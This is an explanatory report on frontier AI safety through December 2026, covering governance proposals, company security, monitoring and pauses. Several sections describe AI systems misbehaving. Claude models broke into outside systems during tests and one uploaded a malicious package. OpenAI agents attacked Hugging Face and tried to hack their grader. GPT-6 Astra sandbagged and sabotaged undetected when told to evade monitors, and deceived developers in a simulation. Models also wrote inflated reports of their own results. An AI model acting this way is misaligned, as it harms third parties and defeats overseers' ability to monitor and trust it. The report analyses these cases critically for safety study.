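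For their sample risk limit, the authors assume that racing would bring a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40% without letting China get ahead. They calculate that this allows each of three leading companies an average risk of about 1% a month. If the companies' risks were independent, the total would reach 40% in about 17 months. If slower development stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, so a longer period would require a lower monthly limit.

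The main objection to slowing down is that China would win. The team puts America's lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. America could speed up again if China came too close. Slowing down might increase America's lead at the most dangerous stage, if companies used the time to make their models harder to steal. But the team thinks American rules can gain only a year or so unless China adopts similar ones, whereas a treaty could gain many years.

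The team was confident that strict limits should begin around the time the automated coder arrives, or immediately if that was very close. In August they disagreed about whether to start immediately. Their November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 implies an automated coder by then too, which by their own rule largely settles the question in favor of starting immediately.

Kokotajlo presented a simpler version of the proposal to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told senators that the leading companies spend about half their compute on AI research, and that cutting this to around 10% would greatly slow the race. He also asked for much more openness about what the companies are doing.

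### What governments had done by December 2026

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had adopted anything like Plan A, and the US government had not imposed the team's limits on American companies. US chip policy still focused mainly on competing with China, and it was inconsistent.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, which would align American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment and make it harder for China to get advanced tools. President Trump, however, announced that China could buy certain chips, as Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged after a meeting in May, according to Fudan University. Plan A would require the opposite of both policies, with the United States and China jointly deciding where new chips go.

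Some of the companies want Washington to compete harder. Anthropic's *2028*, published that May, argued for keeping America ahead by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic presented a secure lead as the better future. Tracking chips would help both this approach and a treaty, so the AI Futures Project supports it even if no deal is in sight.

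The two governments have a dialogue on AI. In August, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that Washington use it to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI's abilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance. Joint guidelines would be a much smaller step than the first year of Plan A, in which both countries stop training and let in each other's inspectors. IFP also reported that the employees' letter had gained over 1,300 signatures.

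Aschenbrenner's government project has supporters in Washington too. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. In December 2026 the leading American companies were still separate private businesses, but Aschenbrenner's prediction had until 2028 to come true.

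## 2026: how the measures inside the companies have fared

Governments have done little to slow AI development, so in 2026 its safety has depended mostly on the companies. By December they had adopted several of the measures that Bowman and Hobbhahn asked for, but one of the most important, keeping models' reasoning readable, was getting weaker.

### Protecting the weights

Hobbhahn wanted at least SL4 security by the time AI could replace a top researcher, which the *AI 2027* team now expects in 2027. Outsiders cannot easily tell how close the companies are to that level. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced stricter isolation for the systems that develop and run such models, and encryption for saved copies of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives no RAND level for these measures, and the measures alone do not show which attackers the company can keep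 out.

Anthropic has been more open about falling short of its own standard. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in an essay of 30 November that the next generation of models required better security and alignment than the company had. Anthropic therefore postponed a training run, partly to better protect the model weights.

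Anthropic had already had trouble controlling who could use its models. It released Claude Mythos only to selected users because the model was so good at hacking. Hart's *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating*, citing Bloomberg, reported that a small unauthorised group had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. This is less serious than a theft of the weights, because a company can cut off a user but cannot take back a copy. The breach also does not show Anthropic's security level, since access controls are separate from the defences around the weights. But it is discouraging, because Anthropic will need to keep out the leading state hackers.

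### Models that broke into outside systems

RAND's scale is about attackers getting in. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved AI getting out.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers in three cybersecurity tests, and in September it added a fourth. The same outside partner had built all four tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on released models, as is normal when testing what a model can do.

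In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that an internal research model and Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked real targets. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January.

Anthropic took about seven months to find that one. Its first search, in July, covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, although Claude may be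 inclined to excuse such behaviour in other versions of itself.

Stan mainly blamed the test, which had accidentally misled the models. Anthropic judged its models more harshly, concluding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that Mythos 5's recklessness concerned the company most. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

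In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took a series of unauthorised actions. This supports the harsher view, because the configuration error cannot explain those actions.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. This shows a limit of Hobbhahn's minimum requirement on scheming, since a model can meet it and still break into a stranger's computer to finish a task.

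In a larger incident that summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

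### Readable reasoning

Investigators relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened at Hugging Face, according to the news site Transformer. Within weeks, OpenAI released a model whose reasoning is much less informative.

GPT-6 Astra still reasons in words. OpenAI found that it is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes, and less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, and took this to mean the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

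That limit is less comforting as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. The AI Security Institute found that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, roughly ten times the limit for Sol. In another test, researchers told models to answer one question while writing out reasoning about something else, and only Astra succeeded.

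#### Whether design is to blame

OpenAI appears to have gone partly against Hobbhahn's advice to avoid designs that make reasoning harder to read. The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model passes its data through the same layers repeatedly to do more computation before writing the next word. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible, according to Fortune (2026).

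Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models becoming more intelligent and not to changes in their design, according to Gizmodo. If Korbak is right, the agreement Hobbhahn wanted would help less than Hobbhahn hoped, because each new model could need fewer words to reason even if every company kept to designs that reason in words.

Transformer noted that the loss has come months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted. The comparison is fair for monitoring, but the cause is different. In the scenario, OpenBrain switches to neuralese, whereas Astra's written reasoning is in ordinary language but leaves more out. OpenAI could still make the comparison exact by removing its limit on recurrent depth.

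#### What the companies have promised

In a July 2025 paper, about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI and Google, called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the argument over Astra had worked on the paper and had agreed at the time on what should happen next.

OpenAI has since made a firmer promise. At Astra's launch, Pachocki said the company would not let its ability to monitor alignment fall below a certain level, and would "withhold scaling" until it regained enough confidence. OpenAI has not said what the level is, so the promise does badly on Bowman's LeCun test. A sceptic in charge of applying it could accept almost any decline by saying the limit was lower.

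#### Whether better alignment makes up for it

In its defence, OpenAI says Astra needs less monitoring because it behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. OpenAI calls alignment its primary protection and monitoring an additional layer, the reverse of Hobbhahn's earlier ordering.

Some of the evidence for better behaviour is weak. Astra often recognises that it is being tested, so Apollo Research, where Hobbhahn works, concluded from its pre-release tests that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Astra cheated 0% of the time on a test that tempts models to cheat on hard problems. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thought a fall from a high rate to almost zero on such specific behaviour suggested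 that OpenAI had covered over particular problems without fixing their cause.

The AI Security Institute simulated its own version of the summer's incidents. Astra wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive software developers, and made useful contributions to their project to win their trust. In some runs it did this after being explicitly told not to use the internet. The institute cautioned that Astra often considered whether the setting was simulated, so it might act differently in the real world. But models from other companies had wrongly concluded that parts of their surroundings were simulated before attacking real systems.

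### Monitoring

In January 2025 Hobbhahn thought nobody had tried very hard to monitor models for scheming. OpenAI at least is now trying much harder. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system with four automated layers:

- probes that look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity;
- a second model that reviews the agent's work;
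- an agent that investigates;
- a further automated investigation, with people to respond to what it finds.

The first two are the kinds of monitor Hobbhahn suggested. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which resembles the testing he wanted. It has also considered how to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide what they are doing.

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week outside test that found gaps in the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July.

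OpenAI also monitors its customers' agents. It checks all of Astra's work with outside tools, which it says takes a significant amount of compute. This goes further than Hobbhahn first asked, since he would have started with a company's internal agents. It also counts against the prediction that companies will refuse any safeguard that uses up their chips.

The monitors have wide coverage, but OpenAI warns that they may miss misaligned behaviour and that an agent may do harm before they step in. A reviewer that reads everything Astra writes learns less than it would have from Sol. Probes become more valuable as the written reasoning gets less informative, because they don't depend on it. But a probe can only flag a suspicious pattern, and somebody still has to work out what the model was doing.

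### Automated alignment research

Monitoring and control are meant to keep AI safe enough to do alignment research. So far AI has been much better at the engineering involved than at open-ended research.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither model had seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models came closer to matching the human method, but they already knew about it, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent such a method.

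In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering. The original researchers judged the results and rejected both.

Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and neither study tested alignment research directly. But alignment research could well be harder. Epoch AI could tell that the models' reports were exaggerated because it had a number to compare with each one. Someone reading an AI's argument that the next model is safe may have no such number, the situation Bowkis and colleagues worried about.

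These failures are compatible with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. An agent that can do all the engineering saves researchers a lot of time even if it has no good ideas. But as models take on more of the work, a company may be able to use them to make models more capable well before it can trust them to work out whether those models are safe. The outlook is better for narrower problems, since Anthropic's agents have already beaten experienced researchers at reducing some kinds of measurable misbehaviour.

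A model might also do poor research on purpose. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was sabotaging safety-related tasks it did not like. His suspicion has not been established, but OpenAI admits that it probably could not catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

#### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

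In 2024, Bowman hoped that interpretability would provide some of the best evidence that a model is safe. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, and the team was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that do this.

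This brings the team close to following Hobbhahn's advice to build monitors even with tools that researchers did not yet fully understand. It also partly replaces written reasoning that models no longer produce. But Lindsey wrote that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. Eighteen months from December 2026 is June 2028, so if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, some of the work will come too late to help judge it.

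### Willingness to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally that Bowman had described in 2024. The Center for AI Safety cited this in November, when it organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay). This is a good argument against one company pausing to give society time to decide, but a weaker one against a company pausing because it has found something wrong with its own model, since it can use the time to fix the problem whatever its rivals do.

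In 2026 OpenAI delayed certain large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra while it wrote stricter safety and security requirements for them. It restarted the main run under the new requirements on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Astra itself went on sale on 3 September.

#### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In September Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. He came to this view because AI had started to speed up its own development that summer and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could barely deceive people or act independently, so studying them to prevent such behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 are much better subjects, and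 he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic countries and their companies agree on limits, and that the United States seek some agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the first proposal and had begun working with such evaluators by November. This is the clearest progress towards the independent judges that Bowman wanted, although even with that access, evaluators cannot order a company to stop.

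Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added proposals for legislation and some voluntary steps. The government would be able to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new model much more capable than the last to improve later ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

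In the most prominent step, Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei called the delay very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said no incident had prompted it.

Six weeks is half the longest delay that Hobbhahn's imaginary company would accept, but Anthropic chose it voluntarily, before anyone had evidence of a disaster. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, Anthropic has started doing what Dickens said companies would already be doing if they really intended to use their AI for alignment work.

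### How much time the delay gains

The AI Futures Project estimated how these steps would affect when dangerous AI arrives. The estimated median effect of the six-week delay was only two to three days, though the team thought its model slightly underestimated it (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying a training run while its research continues. Its staff and their AI systems keep running smaller experiments, and the run that starts in January can use what they discover. Even at the older rate of progress in algorithms, about threefold a year, six weeks of research would make the later run about 13% more efficient, so it would need less compute to reach the same ability. Faster research would increase that figure. The company's later models may hardly be delayed.

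A waiting period, by contrast, slows down the research itself. If a company must always use a somewhat older model to improve its next one, that next model arrives later, and the company must then wait before using it too. The delays build up as AI does more of the research.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
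| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day wait attracted less attention, but by these estimates it would gain about five to seven times as much time before AI can fully automate research as the training delay would. That depends on Anthropic keeping the wait in place throughout the period, and so far the company has promised only an experiment. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland called generous. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

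Lifland's figure of two to three days measures lost time, but Amodei wanted the delay mainly to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work on protecting the model weights could be well worthwhile even if the next model is just as capable when it arrives. Nobody outside the company yet knows how much the work has improved security.

The larger disagreement is about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement. His team would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to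 show China that America is serious about a deal. But the team supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and outside evaluators inside the companies.

The team's criticism about timing is persuasive. It estimates that even the law Amodei proposes would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, while he hoped for an extra year or two. Amodei would let an agency make the waiting period much longer, and the delay he hoped for depends on the agency doing so.

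### How much influence the staff have

Shlegeris's plan for an irresponsible company relied on about ten concerned employees to adopt safeguards designed by people outside the company. The plan works only if the employees can talk to these outsiders and keep their jobs.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

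The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged people from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company needs rules about what its staff may share, especially if it wants the strict security that these plans call for. But the same rules can make it risky for staff to tell an outside evaluator about a problem. In September Transformer had praised OpenAI for letting employees speak candidly, after Korbak said publicly that he was "deeply worried" about losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues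 with similar worries now have to consider whether they could be fired for talking to an evaluator.

Far more than ten employees are worried. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders think they can fix the problem, while others think training should stop.

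Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Hobbhahn had imagined something similar. This would prevent customers from misusing a model, but a scheming model could do the most damage inside the company, and fewer outsiders could notice if it did.

OpenAI responded to the report by saying that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Amodei announced the training delay six days later. He did not attribute it to staff pressure, and the decision may well have come before the report, so the delay is weak evidence of employees' influence. Employees can at least make it harder for a company to recruit and keep the people it needs. Amodei writes that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices once they start losing candidates over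 them.
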